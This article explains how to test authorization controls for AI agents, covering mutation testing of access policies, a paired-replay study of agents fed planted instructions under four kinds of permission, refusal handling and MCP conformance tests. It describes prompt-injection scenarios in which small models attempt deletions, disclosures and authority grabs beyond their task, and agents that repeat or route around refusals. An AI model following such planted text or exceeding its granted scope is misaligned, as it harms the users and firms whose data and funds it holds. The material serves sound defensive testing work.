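Zhu and Wang's system labels what the agent reads. If the agent later sends an outsider a message that uses a confidential document, the system treats the message as a disclosure, which needs its own permission. The read succeeded in every scenario, and the system refused the message that followed.

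The accounts-payable agent might have permission to read the prices each supplier charges Firm A and to email suppliers, but it must not tell one supplier what another charges.

| The agent reads | The agent then emails | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Orlebar Freight's prices | Firm A's finance manager | The email goes out |
| Firm A's delivery address | A rival of Orlebar Freight | The email goes out |
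| Orlebar Freight's prices | A rival of Orlebar Freight | The read succeeds, but no email goes out |

A system that blocked all email to the rival would fail the second test, and one that never let the prices leave the database would fail the first. The tester should also reverse the steps of the third test. If the agent emails the rival before it reads the prices, it can't have leaked them, so both steps should succeed. The tester then repeats the forbidden pair with the read in the browser and the email through the API, because the label has to persist when the agent switches interfaces.

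The label can still get lost. Zhu and Wang note that screenshots, the clipboard and shared files all need their own rules. A language model can also read a price and later retype it without referring to the document. For very sensitive data, the provider may prefer a cruder rule, such as blocking email to other suppliers in any session where the agent has read Orlebar's prices.

### Interfaces missing from the list

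The 96 requests from unlisted interfaces were easier to refuse than they might seem, because they still went through the system's authorization check. A forgotten command that writes directly to the database would bypass that check, and Zhu and Wang's guarantees don't cover such commands.

They recommend building the list backwards, from each place where data can change permanently to every interface that leads there. If the provider starts from the table of suppliers' bank details, it might find a self-service page for suppliers, a bulk import and a support engineer's database console. It can then draw these paths as a graph, delete the shared check, and look for any interface that still connects to the data, because that path bypasses the check. The provider has to repeat this whenever a developer adds a command, script, endpoint or tool.

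An unrestricted command line is a particular problem because the agent can use it to write new programs, which nobody can list in advance. Zhu and Wang's system accepts only specific commands with fixed fields. A provider that wants to give the agent an ordinary command line has to rely on the database permissions attached to the agent's credentials.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a second system that enforces the same permission in an API and a browser. Each permission combines an action with a resource, such as reading the calendar for October 15, 2026. When an agent calls an API or uses a web page, AC4A works out which permissions the step needs and blocks it unless the user's grants cover all of them. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet.

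AC4A relies on each application to correctly identify which resource an API endpoint or part of a web page exposes. If the calendar's web page labels an entry with the wrong date, an agent could read that entry in the browser even though the API would block access to it. A tester can look for such errors by granting access only to October 15, then requesting October 15 and 16 through both the API and the browser.

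### Testing the tests with deliberate faults

The ablation removed controls to see which scenarios would go wrong. A provider can use the same idea to check how good its own tests are, through mutation testing. The tester puts one deliberate fault into a copy of the policy or the enforcement code, creating a "mutant", then runs the test suite. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the suite would probably miss the same fault in production. The fake bank that makes every payment twice works on this principle.

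Zhu and Wang introduced 24 faults into their map of interfaces, such as an added path that bypassed the shared check, and 720 faults into the translation of requests. Their system caught all of them. They also altered the records of finished runs in 26 ways to test the program that checks those records, and the program rejected every alteration.

In some of those 26 cases, they recomputed the checksums after making the change. Otherwise the program might have rejected the record for its bad checksum without examining the altered content. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also guards against this by giving each mutant an expected reason for rejection and not counting mutants that only corrupt an outer hash.

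### A mutation score for five rules

Long before AI agents, researchers compiled standard ways to introduce faults into access policies, which they call operators. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (Ennahbaoui and El Hajji, 2013) lists operators that turn a permission into a prohibition, turn a prohibition into a permission, or add a rule. *A Generic Metamodel For Security Policies Mutation* (Mouelhi, Fleurey and Baudry, 2008) includes one that removes a rule.

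Suppose Firm A has this policy:

1. Clerks may read invoices.
2. Clerks may prepare payments.
3. Managers may read invoices.
4. Managers may approve payments.
5. Clerks must not approve payments.

The policy engine refuses any request that no rule permits, and a prohibition overrides a permission. The test suite has one test for each rule. Four tests each send a request that the engine should allow. In the fifth, a clerk tries to approve a payment, which the engine should refuse.

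Users can also change suppliers' bank details, so the service has four actions. Two roles and four actions make eight combinations, five of which appear in the rules. The tester can therefore make three mutants, each of which adds a permission for one of the other combinations.

| Deliberate fault | Mutants | Killed | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a permission into a prohibition | 4 | 4 | None |
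| Turn a prohibition into a permission | 1 | 1 | None |
| Remove a rule | 5 | 4 | The policy without rule 5 |
| Add a permission | 3 | 0 | Managers may prepare payments, clerks may change bank details, managers may change bank details |

The suite kills 9 of the 13 mutants. But if nobody is both a clerk and a manager, no test of the engine's decisions could kill the policy without rule 5, because the engine would still refuse the clerk by default. This is an equivalent mutant, meaning that its text differs from the original but all its decisions are the same. The mutation score leaves equivalent mutants out:

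Mutation score = killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 9 ÷ (13 − 1) = 75%

Three more negative tests, one for each combination that the rules don't mention, raise the score to 12 out of 12.

If Firm A later makes one of its clerks a manager too, only rule 5 stops that person from approving payments. Removing the rule then changes a decision, so the mutant is no longer equivalent and the score falls to 12 out of 13. The tester needs a ninth test, in which someone with both roles tries to approve a payment. Testers should therefore be cautious about dismissing a surviving mutant as equivalent.

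If the tester adds "managers must not change bank details" to this policy, its decisions stay the same, so the mutant is equivalent to the original. Ennahbaoui and El Hajji overlook this possibility when they write that their operators never produce equivalent mutants because each mutant contains different rules from the original. In *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (2007), Martin and Xie claim more narrowly that reversing a rule should produce an equivalent mutant only if no request can reach that rule, which is itself a strong sign of a mistake in the policy.

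### Why covering every rule isn't enough

Coverage measures how much of a policy or program the tests run. Line coverage, for example, is the share of lines of code the tests run. The first five tests covered all of Firm A's rules but missed three of the 12 detectable faults, because testing the existing rules doesn't reveal an extra rule.

Users are also unlikely to report such faults. A clerk who loses access will complain, but a system that gives too much access seems to work normally, as Shen (2023) points out in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques*. Shen's example is the bank Capital One, which discovered a breach four months after the misconfiguration that caused it. The breach affected more than 100 million people.

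Tests can also cover an existing rule without revealing a fault in it. *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) explains that to reveal a fault, a test must reach the faulty part of the policy, produce a different result there than the correct policy would, and carry that difference through to the final decision. Coverage guarantees only the first of these conditions.

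A test with an approved invoice covers the rule on preparing payments, but it gives the same result if a developer has deleted the rule's approval condition. With a pending invoice, deleting the condition changes the rule's result, though a second rule may still permit the request.

Martin and Xie measured this gap on 11 policies. Their best set of requests covered 98.6% of the rules on average but killed only 59% of the mutants. The true score may be somewhat higher, since they couldn't identify every equivalent mutant. The requests killed fewer than 11% of the mutants with faults in how the engine resolves conflicts between rules. In Firm A's policy, a fault of this kind might let permissions override prohibitions, and only the ninth test would reveal it. Xu and colleagues cite later work in which tests that covered every rule scored as low as 26% on some policies.

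Recent results for agents are similar. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 mutants of ten multi-agent workflows, for example by changing which agent may use a tool. Because a model doesn't always behave the same way, they ran each test three times on both the original and the mutant and took the majority result. The best of three ordinary test suites detected 71.7% of the mutants from changes in tool use and handovers between agents, but only 55.9% of those from forbidden tool calls.

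Those suites detected removed restrictions least often, in 19–28% of cases. In this experiment, removing the restriction didn't make the tool available, because nobody had added a permission for it. The fault resembles the removal of rule 5. A reference suite that tested every permission, restriction and handover detected all the mutants.

Mutation testing can also expose a fault in the checking software. It revealed a gap that the developers had unknowingly shipped in the verifier of *Text2NGAC* (2026), a system that extracts access policies from text.

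### Finding out which check refused

A forbidden change may fail on the web page for a reason unrelated to the shared policy, such as the page not showing clerks the "Edit" button. Ennahbaoui and El Hajji call such rules hidden mechanisms. They propose turning off all the known checks and running the tests again, though they hadn't yet tried this on a real system.

In a test copy, the provider would turn off the shared policy and repeat the forbidden change through all five interfaces. Each attempt should succeed. If the web page still blocks the change, it has its own rule, and the earlier block there was not evidence that the shared policy worked.

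If the provider keeps the extra rule as a second barrier, it should test the shared policy with a request sent directly to the server behind the page, because an agent that controls a browser can often send such a request itself.

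## Testing the same forbidden request under four kinds of permission

When a tester runs a whole agent, the model may be the reason a forbidden action doesn't happen. Suppose a supplier's email to Firm A contains a planted instruction to delete invoice A-1072. If the invoice is still there afterwards, the model may have ignored the instruction, or the invoice service may have refused the model's request to delete it. The provider needs to know which happened, because a model that ignores this email may follow one with different wording.

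In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) separated the two by sending the same request from a model to a service under four kinds of permission.

### Attempted and executed violations

Benchmarks differ in what they count as a successful attack. In *MMSkillRisk* (2026), the attack success rate includes any forbidden operation that the agent submits, even if it is then blocked. *RecreationWorld* (2026) also counts blocked attempts, such as attempts to reach the network or protected files. AgentDojo judges an attack by the resulting state and the record of tool calls, according to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026). If an agent requested a deletion in 30 of 100 runs and the service always refused, counting submitted requests would give a success rate of 30%, while checking for deleted files would give 0%. A check of the final state can also miss a partly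 completed attack, as *AgentArmor* (2025) notes.

Hagverdiyev defines the two events separately. A request q = (a, r, x) consists of an action a, a resource r and arguments x, such as an amount. I(t) is the set of requests that the user's task t permits, and Y(q, p) is what happens when the service receives q under permission p.

C(q, t) = 1 if q is not in I(t), and 0 otherwise

H(q, p, t) = C(q, t) if Y(q, p) = executed, and 0 otherwise

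C records an attempted violation, which Hagverdiyev calls compromise, and H records an executed one. If the clerk asked the agent only to read invoice A-1072 and the agent requests its deletion, C is 1 under any permission. H is 1 if the service deletes the invoice and 0 if it refuses, so a narrower permission can change only H for this request.

Hagverdiyev compares two permissions by subtracting one value of H from the other for the same request. If the researcher ran the agent again for each permission, the model might request a deletion the first time and a harmless read the second, which would make the second permission look better than it was.

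An earlier experiment shows the difficulty. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told models not to transfer more than $1,000 at once or split a larger payment. One simulated bank blocked violations and the other allowed them. In scenarios that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs at the first bank and completed one in 41% at the second. The second bank blocked nothing, so the gap doesn't represent blocked attempts. The two percentages partly describe different requests. In the paper's example, the model requested one transfer of $2,000 at the first bank and two of $1,000 at the second.

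### How paired replay works

Hagverdiyev's method, paired replay, has five steps:

1. The model sees the user's task and the available tools, and requests the document it needs. The test program sends this request under all four permissions and continues only if the results are the same.
2. The model reads the document, which contains a planted instruction, and chooses its next request.
3. The program freezes the action, resource and arguments of that request.
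4. For each permission, the program resets the service, repeats the earlier steps to reach the same state, and sends the frozen request.
5. If the service refuses, the model sees the refusal and makes one more decision.

The reset matters because a deletion under the first permission would remove the file before the next replay. The service would then report that the file didn't exist, and a careless tester would record that as a refusal.

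| Permission | What the service checks |
|---|---|
| Broad token | The signature, the intended service, the task and the expiry time, with no limit on actions or resources |
| Scoped token | The same, and that the token lists the requested action and resource |
| Key-bound token | The same as for a scoped token, and that the sender holds a particular private key |
| Policy engine | The service sends the token's contents and the request to OPA, which checks the action and resource, and the service refuses if it gets no valid answer |

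Hagverdiyev wrote the list of permitted actions and resources for each task by hand, and the model had no way to extend it.

### 2,054 attempts and 1,649 executions

The experiment had 128 scenarios, divided equally among files, calendars, email and payments. In each domain, the planted instructions covered four goals: destroying something, disclosing it, causing an effect outside the system, and gaining more authority. Before running any model, Hagverdiyev carried out the permitted action and the attack in every scenario to confirm that both were possible, so that no model could pass just because the attack was impossible.

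Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, went through each scenario ten times. They made 6,374 valid decisions after reading the planted instruction. The model made a permitted request in 2,463 of them, called no tool in 1,857, and went outside its task in 2,054.

| Model | Attempted violations | Executed with a broad token | Failed even with a broad token | Executed under the other three permissions |
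|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 182 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 164 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 38 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,054 | 1,649 | 405 | 0 |

The service didn't refuse any of the 2,463 permitted requests under any of the four permissions. These requests are the positive controls for the column of zeros.

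The 405 requests in the fourth column failed for reasons unrelated to scope. In one calendar scenario, the planted text told Llama 3.1 to share the "project" calendar with an outsider. The model instead tried to list events in a calendar called "project-1", which the service couldn't find. The service replied "not found" when the model had a broad token and "forbidden" under the other three permissions. A tester who ran only the scoped version would have credited the policy with preventing harm that couldn't have happened. The narrower permissions prevented 1,649 executions, about a fifth fewer than the number of refusals.

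The models' ranking also depends on whether the measure is attempted or executed violations. Gemma attempted the most violations and Llama 3.1 the third most, but the two swapped places for violations executed with a broad token.

Planted instructions didn't cause every violation. With a broad token, Llama 3.2 executed one forbidden request before it had read any planted text and another in a control run that contained none.

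### Tests for key-bound tokens and the policy engine

The three narrower permissions all scored zero, so the main experiment found no extra benefit from key binding or a policy engine. But it didn't include the threat that key binding addresses, a thief who copies a token. An agent that follows a planted instruction still holds the right key and signs the forbidden request itself. Under the key-bound condition, the service checked scope first, so a request outside the scope never reached the key check. The 2,054 refusals therefore provide no evidence that the key check worked.

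In this example, the accounts-payable agent has permission to read and pay invoice A-1072. The table compares what each design should do, based on the checks it makes.

| Request | Broad token | Scoped token | Key-bound token | Policy engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads A-1072 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The agent deletes A-1072 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A thief reads A-1072 with a copy of the token | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
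| The agent pays A-1072 a second time | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Blocking the second payment in the last row requires a separate record of used approvals, which KedgeFlow and similar systems keep. A key-bound token doesn't help because the agent can sign a new proof for that payment.

The key-bound tokens follow Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a standard defined by Fett, Campbell and colleagues in *RFC 9449*. The authorization server ties the token to a public key. With each request, the agent sends a proof signed with the matching private key. The proof contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.

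Hagverdiyev tested this with eight scripted cases, all of which gave the expected result.

| Case | Required result |
|---|---|
| Valid token and proof | Allow |
| Valid proof, but an action outside the token's scope | Refuse |
| Stolen token without the private key | Refuse |
| Proof from a different key | Refuse |
| Proof that the sender has already used | Refuse |
| Proof for a different type of request, such as reading instead of deleting | Refuse |
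| Proof for a different web address | Refuse |
| Proof with the hash of a different token | Refuse |

Fett and colleagues list twelve checks that a server must make on every proof, and these eight cases don't test all of them. The provider could add a proof that is an hour old, a proof that names "none" as its signature algorithm, and a signed token of another type sent as a proof. To create the hour-old proof, the tester has to change the time and then sign again with the right key, as with the altered caller context in the reimbursement workflow.

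The key check should accept some altered requests, because a proof covers the web address only up to the question mark and doesn't cover the request body. If the invoice number comes after the question mark, an unused proof for A-1072 also fits a request for B-2207, so the tenant rule has to block it. A proof sent with a €500 payment would also still be valid if somebody changed the amount to €5,000 in transit. The standard relies on an encrypted connection to prevent that, though a provider can add more fields to what the agent signs.

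For the policy engine, Hagverdiyev used 17 prohibited requests and four permitted ones as positive controls, and all 21 gave the expected decision.

### The agent's behaviour after a refusal

A refusal stops one request, but the agent keeps running. Hagverdiyev counted the agent's next decision as a safe continuation if the agent made a permitted request that succeeded or called no tool. With scoped tokens, the share of safe continuations ranged from 53.9% for Mistral (83 of 154) to 100% for Qwen3 (113 of 113). The other decisions included unusable output and repeated requests, such as Llama 3.1 requesting the "project-1" calendar again after the service had refused it.

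This measure doesn't penalize an agent for giving up. An accounts-payable agent that stopped work after its first refusal would score 100%. In one scenario, the user wanted a summary of a report, and the planted text was an instruction to delete the file. Gemma called no tool after the refusal, which counted as safe, but the study didn't check whether the user ever got the summary.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks every tool call against a formal policy, then ran five Qwen models on simulated customer service tasks. When the system blocked a call, some agents received only a notice that it hadn't gone through. Others also received the rule they had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

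| | Bare refusal | Refusal with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions the agent later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Explaining the refusals reduced pointless repetition. Without explanations, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 actions. The difference in completed tasks could easily be due to chance. An agent should never complete some of the refused actions, such as changing another customer's order, so the low recovery rates are less alarming than they look.

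Explanations don't always change what an agent does. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 68 runs in which agents kept planning operations without a required safeguard after the system had correctly told them that the safeguard was missing.

The provider should test two kinds of refusal. If the agent tries to pay an invoice that no manager has approved, it should ask for approval, and the same request should succeed once a manager approves it. If the agent requests Firm B's invoice, it should move on to Firm A's other invoices. In both cases the tester counts how often the agent repeats the request, tries another way around the refusal or abandons the rest of its work.

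### A small test in AgentDojo

Hagverdiyev also tried the broad and scoped permissions on six AgentDojo tasks, three in banking and three that involved looking up calendar entries. The only model tested was Llama 3.2 3B.

| Planted instruction | Permission | Runs | Runs that reached the instruction | Successful attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Broad | 24 | – | 0 | 9 |
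| No | Scoped | 24 | – | 0 | 9 |
| Yes | Broad | 24 | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| Yes | Scoped | 24 | 17 | 0 | 6 |

In seven of the 24 scoped runs with a planted instruction, the agent never read the instruction, so those runs don't test the policy. The narrower scope didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, but the model completed few under either permission. A third of the 96 runs ended because the model produced an invalid request.

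Half the runs used paired replay until the two permissions gave different results, and the other half sampled the model afresh for each permission. With a broad token, 7 of 12 attacks succeeded in the paired-replay runs and 4 of 12 in the fresh-sampling runs. That difference is too small to favour either method.

### What zero failures can support

Suppose every forbidden request has the same unknown chance q of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that N requests in a row all fail is (1 − q)^N. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

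(1 − q)^N = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 2,054 refusals, the bound is about 0.15%. Only 1,649 of those requests could have done harm, and using that number gives 0.18%.

But neither figure estimates the risk in a real company. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, set out the assumptions behind such bounds. The tests must cover situations in the same proportions as real use, they must be independent, and the tester must be able to detect every failure. Engineers can come close to meeting these assumptions for a nuclear reactor's protection system, which has to recognize a known list of emergencies. They tested the one at the Sizewell B power station in Britain on 5,000 simulated emergencies.

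Hagverdiyev's tests don't meet the first two assumptions. The 2,054 requests came from at most 128 scenarios, and repeating a request adds little evidence, as with the 500 refusals in the reimbursement workflow. Even counting each scenario as one independent test, the bound would be 3/128, or 2.3%. More importantly, Hagverdiyev wrote the scenarios by hand, so nobody knows how their mix compares with what agents attempt in real use.

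Bishop and Povyakalo show how much a bound on the failure rate can depend on the mix of demands. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of demand, which gives a bound of about 0.1%. One kind had only six tests, because the testers expected it to make up 0.2% of real use. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%. An attacker could choose that kind every time, and the six passes alone support a bound of only 39%.

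The same could happen to the accounts-payable provider if its suite had thousands of attempts to read Firm B's invoices and six attempts to change a supplier's bank details. A thief would be more interested in the bank details. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 300 extra tests of the under-tested kind lower the bound from 4% to 0.22%. The provider's extra tests should vary the supplier, the interface and the identity.

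Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug trial reports no cases of a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Hagverdiyev's definition of a violation includes the arguments of a request, but the automatic check compares only the action and resource. If a task permits a €500 payment to a supplier and the agent pays €5,000, the check misses the violation.

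The zeros are still good evidence for the narrower conclusion that the service checked each request against a fixed list and refused whatever wasn't on it, in four domains and without refusing any permitted request. Hagverdiyev expected this result from a correctly enforced list, and presents measuring attempts and executions separately as the main contribution.

The zeros also removed one possible advantage of paired replay. If X and Y are the outcomes under two permissions, the variance of their difference is

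Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

Using the same request for both can make the outcomes correlated, which increases the last term and makes the estimate more precise. But when Y is always zero, the last two terms are also zero, so pairing doesn't improve precision. In simulations based on the recorded decisions, fresh sampling was just as accurate. Pairing should help more when comparing two policies that each let some forbidden requests through.

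### When to script the request

Hagverdiyev also ran the scenarios on two stronger commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. After reading planted text, neither model requested anything outside its task in a combined 487 valid decisions. That is encouraging for the models, but because no forbidden request reached the service, a provider that tested only with Luna could give its agent a broad token and never see a failure.

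| Question | Who should choose the request |
|---|---|
| Does the service refuse this action? | The tester, in a script |
| Has an old fault come back? | The tester, in a script |
| Would a new policy decide differently from the old one? | A model or the tester, once, with the same request sent under both policies |
| How often does the model attempt something forbidden? | The model, in many fresh runs |
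| Which forbidden requests has nobody thought of? | The model |
| What does the agent do after a refusal? | The tester can script the first request, but the model must choose the next |

A weak model may be more useful than a strong one for finding new requests. The service receives the same structured request whichever model wrote it, so a small model that follows planted instructions can produce requests that test a more careful agent's permissions. Small models also make mistakes that a person might not think to script, such as the request for "project-1".

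The provider can then keep the requests and replay them whenever the policy changes. Sankar and colleagues replayed 7,720 recorded requests through their checker and got the original decision every time. If a replay after a policy change gives a different decision, somebody should check whether the new decision was intended.

### Who decides what the task permits

The experiment depends on a correct list of permitted requests for each task. Claude helped label the scenarios in three passes. The first two passes differed on which actions were harmful in 24 of the 128 cases. A person other than the author then reviewed those 24 cases and 16 others and confirmed all 40 final labels, but no person independently labelled the whole set.

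In ordinary use, somebody has to produce such a list from the user's request, and many requests don't contain enough information. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the 60 user tasks in a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, by how much they leave open, and only 18 are fully specified. "Pay the urgent invoices" is also underspecified, because the agent has to read the invoices before anyone can list the permitted payments.

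In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to derive the permission from the request itself, so that "send $100 to Bob" permits only that transfer. According to Hagverdiyev, their system could authorize 71 of 100 original tasks without asking the user anything, and all 100 once the requests were made more precise. If the accounts-payable provider uses such a system, it also needs to test the permissions the system creates. For "pay the urgent invoices", the tester would include one invoice due tomorrow, one due next month, and one whose supplier has written "URGENT" at the top.

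## The rule that every MUST NOT in MCP needs a test

The accounts-payable agent reaches the invoice service through MCP, so it also has to follow rules that neither the provider nor its customers wrote. The MCP specification sets out how a client (the program that sends an agent's tool calls) and a server (the program that offers the tools) must behave towards each other. Most developers don't implement the specification themselves. They use a software development kit (SDK), a library that implements it in one programming language.

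The MCP specification is in English, and each SDK's maintainers translate it into code separately, so two SDKs can disagree even though both teams believe they have followed it. In 2026 MCP's maintainers adopted a rule, SEP-2484, to expose such disagreements earlier. Under this rule, a change to the protocol's observable behaviour becomes final only once the project's shared test suite includes a test for it. A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the design document behind each significant change, and MCP's index of proposals dates this one to March 27, 2026. The July 28 revision was the first release to require such tests, according to the programme entry for a talk by Carleton (2026), a core maintainer at Anthropic who leads the testing effort.

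### What the capital letters mean

Certain capitalized words in internet standards, such as MUST NOT, have fixed meanings that the IETF set out in 1997. In MCP's test suite, each of these words has its own consequence.

| Word | Meaning | Result of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| MUST, MUST NOT | An absolute requirement or prohibition | Failure |
| SHOULD, SHOULD NOT | A recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason | Warning |
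| MAY | A free choice | None, because there is no test |

A MUST NOT converts easily into a negative test, because no excuse can turn a violation into a pass.

### A row for every requirement

Each proposal gets a traceability file listing every sentence in its specification that contains MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD or SHOULD NOT. Each row links a sentence either to a check in the test suite or to a written reason for not testing it. So the rule doesn't strictly require a test for every MUST NOT, because a written reason is also enough.

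SEP-2484 accepts two kinds of reason for leaving a rule untested. The first is that the behaviour can be observed from outside, but the test software can't yet express the check. The row should then link to an open issue so that somebody comes back to it. The second is that the rule concerns something that never appears in the messages between programs, such as how a client stores data or displays an error. These rows need only the reason, and a proposal that contains only such rules needs no test.

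The proposal's sponsor, a maintainer who guides it through review, confirms that every sentence has a row. Other maintainers review the test code, and the test must pass on a working version of the change. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* repeats these conditions. According to a November 2026 post on the protocol's blog, proposals for the March 30, 2027 release must be final by about mid-January, so a proposal that still lacks its test then will have to wait for a later release.

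Writing an exclusion takes a minute, while writing a test may take days, so a sponsor who wants to finish has a reason to exclude too much. SEP-2484 suggests treating a file with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions as a warning sign. Model Context Protocol's *new-sep* instructions cover how a coding agent drafts these files. The agent may propose exclusions, but a person has to approve them, and a doubtful row becomes a check by default.

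### Credentials sent to the wrong server

One MUST NOT in the July revision concerns client credentials. A client that needs a login usually registers with an authorization server, which gives it an ID and often a secret. These credentials identify the client and are separate from the access token, which carries the user's permission.

An MCP server publishes a metadata document that names its authorization server. If the document for the provider's invoice server changes to name a different one, the provider may have changed its login system. But an attacker who had taken over the invoice server could make the same change, so that clients would send their secrets to a machine the attacker controls. Reusing the old client ID can also go wrong without an attacker. The Model Context Protocol's 2026 specification treats each authorization server as independent, with its own client IDs, so the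 old ID might not be registered with the new server or might belong to another program.

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) states that when the authorization server changes, "clients MUST NOT reuse client credentials from a different authorization server" and must register again with the new one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists this new rule among the minor changes, as SEP-2352.

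The suite tests a client by starting a simulated server, running the client against it and recording the messages, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework*. Testing the credential rule this way requires one simulated MCP server and two simulated authorization servers, P and Q.

| Step | Test program | Correct client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names P in the metadata and requires a login | Registers with P, receives the ID "p-4471" and a secret, logs in and calls a tool |
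| 2 | Names Q in the metadata and rejects the client's token with code 401 | Reads the metadata again and finds Q |
| 3 | Records every request that reaches Q | Registers with Q without sending "p-4471" or P's secret |
| 4 | Issues new credentials from Q | Logs in at Q and calls the tool again |

The test searches Q's record of requests and fails if P's ID or secret appears anywhere in it. Clients often encode the two together in a header, so the test program has to decode each request before searching it.

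Steps 1 and 4 are positive controls. Step 1 shows that the client had credentials it could have reused. Without the later steps, a client that gave up after the 401 would pass only because it sent nothing to Q.

Some correct clients need a different test. A client can use a web address as its ID, and it may present the same ID to both P and Q because any authorization server can look up the client's details at that address. The simulated servers shouldn't advertise support for these IDs, or the test may fail a correct client. If a person registered the client with P by hand, the client should stop and show an error when it finds Q. The control is then to enter credentials for Q and check that the client connects.

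The project's file for this proposal has six rows, which mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, a report on a separate MCP library, reproduced in June 2026.

| Requirement | Check or reason for exclusion |
|---|---|
| Don't use one authorization server's credentials at another | `sep-2352-no-cross-as-credential-reuse` |
| Don't reuse credentials after the authorization server changes | `sep-2352-no-reuse-on-as-change` |
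| Register again after the change | `sep-2352-reregister-on-as-change` |
| Keep separate registration records for each authorization server | Excluded: internal storage |
| File stored credentials under the identifier of the server that issued them | Excluded: internal state |
| Show an error if credentials registered by hand no longer match | Excluded: user interface |

In the project's format, the second row looks roughly like this, with its sentence shortened:

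```yaml
- check: sep-2352-no-reuse-on-as-change
  text: 'clients MUST NOT reuse client credentials
    from a different authorization server'
```

The exclusions matter little here. A client that keeps all its secrets in one unlabelled list breaks the fourth and fifth requirements, but it does harm only when it sends a secret to the wrong server, and the other checks test for that.

### Traps and a deliberately broken client

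A related proposal, SEP-2468, requires clients to verify which authorization server they are dealing with. Paul Carleton added two tests for it in May 2026 and described them in *feat(sep-2468): cover the remaining untested traceability rows*.

In one test, the simulated authorization server returns a metadata document that gives an attacker's address as its source, so the client should reject it. The document also lists login addresses that appear nowhere else, so any request to one of them proves that the client used the document. A client that correctly rejects the document might then try the standard addresses. It gets "not found" but doesn't fail the test, because it never requested the addresses listed in the document.

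The other test adds a slash to the end of the server's identifier. Many programs treat the two versions as the same web address, but the specification requires an exact match, so the client should refuse to continue. To check the test itself, Carleton wrote a broken client, like a mutant in mutation testing, that normalized both addresses before comparing them. It passed all 14 checks in an existing scenario but failed the new test.

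The credential test also needs a broken client that sends P's secret to Q. If that client passes the test, the search of Q's records doesn't work.

### Disputes, pinned versions and known failures

Under SEP-2484, a disagreement between a test and the specification is treated as a bug in the test. Suppose the credential test failed a client for presenting a portable ID to both servers. The client's developer would open an issue quoting the sentence in the specification that permits this. Only a maintainer of the suite can label the test "disputed", which stops it counting towards any SDK's score until someone resolves the question. If the developer and the maintainer can't agree on what the specification means, either can ask the core maintainers for a ruling.

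The scores matter because MCP ranks its official SDKs in tiers. Tier 1 requires a 100% pass rate and Tier 2 requires 80%. If an SDK passed all 40 checks that apply to it, then failed two of five newly added ones, its rate would drop to 95.6% (43 out of 45) and it would no longer qualify for Tier 1, even though its code hadn't changed. To prevent this, the maintainers run tier assessments against a pinned release, a fixed version of the test suite. New checks count only when a later assessment adopts a newer release. An SDK can still lose its place by failing existing tests, as Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* allows a demotion from Tier 1 if any test keeps failing for four weeks.

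A pass rate therefore means little without the version of the suite. The web framework Plain runs a pinned version against its MCP server. Another project's *Conformance evidence* records the version, the exact commit and a checksum of the code, and describes the result as "evidence, not certification". A perfect score doesn't guarantee the top tier, because the tiers also depend on matters such as how quickly maintainers deal with reported bugs. The official Ruby SDK passed 100% of its tests at version 1.0 but met the requirements only for Tier 2, according to a listing on the MCP blog.

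An SDK that doesn't yet pass every scenario can have a list of expected failures. The automated run fails if a scenario outside the list fails or if a listed scenario starts to pass, so somebody has to remove passing scenarios from the list. The list can still hide new failures because, in the June 2026 version, it names whole scenarios. If one of eight checks in a listed scenario fails today and a second fails tomorrow, the run still succeeds.

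The accounts-payable provider could use such a list for missing features but shouldn't use one for its negative tests, where an expected failure is a known way for one customer to reach another's records or for the agent to pay twice.

### How much the suite leaves out

The traceability files can be used to count the requirements that lack a test. mcpkit's report covers 159 requirements from 12 proposals. The suite had checks for 79 of them, excluded 78, and had planned but unwritten checks for the other two. For 18 of the excluded requirements, another change had made the requirement unnecessary or moved it to an optional extension. The other 60, plus the two with unwritten checks, make 62 live requirements without a test.

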